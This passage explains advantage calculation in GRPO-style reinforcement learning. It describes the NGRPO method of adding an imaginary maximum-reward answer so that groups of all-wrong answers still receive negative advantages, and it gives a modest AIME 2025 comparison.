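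Fixed advantages also have risks. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a method that gives every right answer +0.1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. One training run with this method collapsed, and the number of problems the model fully solved fell sharply.

They preferred to keep the relative calculation and add one fixed point to it, an imaginary answer with the maximum reward. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from eight wrong answers, because their rewards are equal. With the imaginary answer included, each wrong answer gets an advantage of about −0.35, so training pushes the model to try something else. Within 256 attempts per problem, their model solved 60% of the 2025 AIME problems, against 53% for GRPO. The difference is two problems out of thirty, which is only modest evidence for the method. The imaginary answer also wouldn't help an answer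 worth 0.9 in a group of 1s, because adding another 1 only raises the mean.
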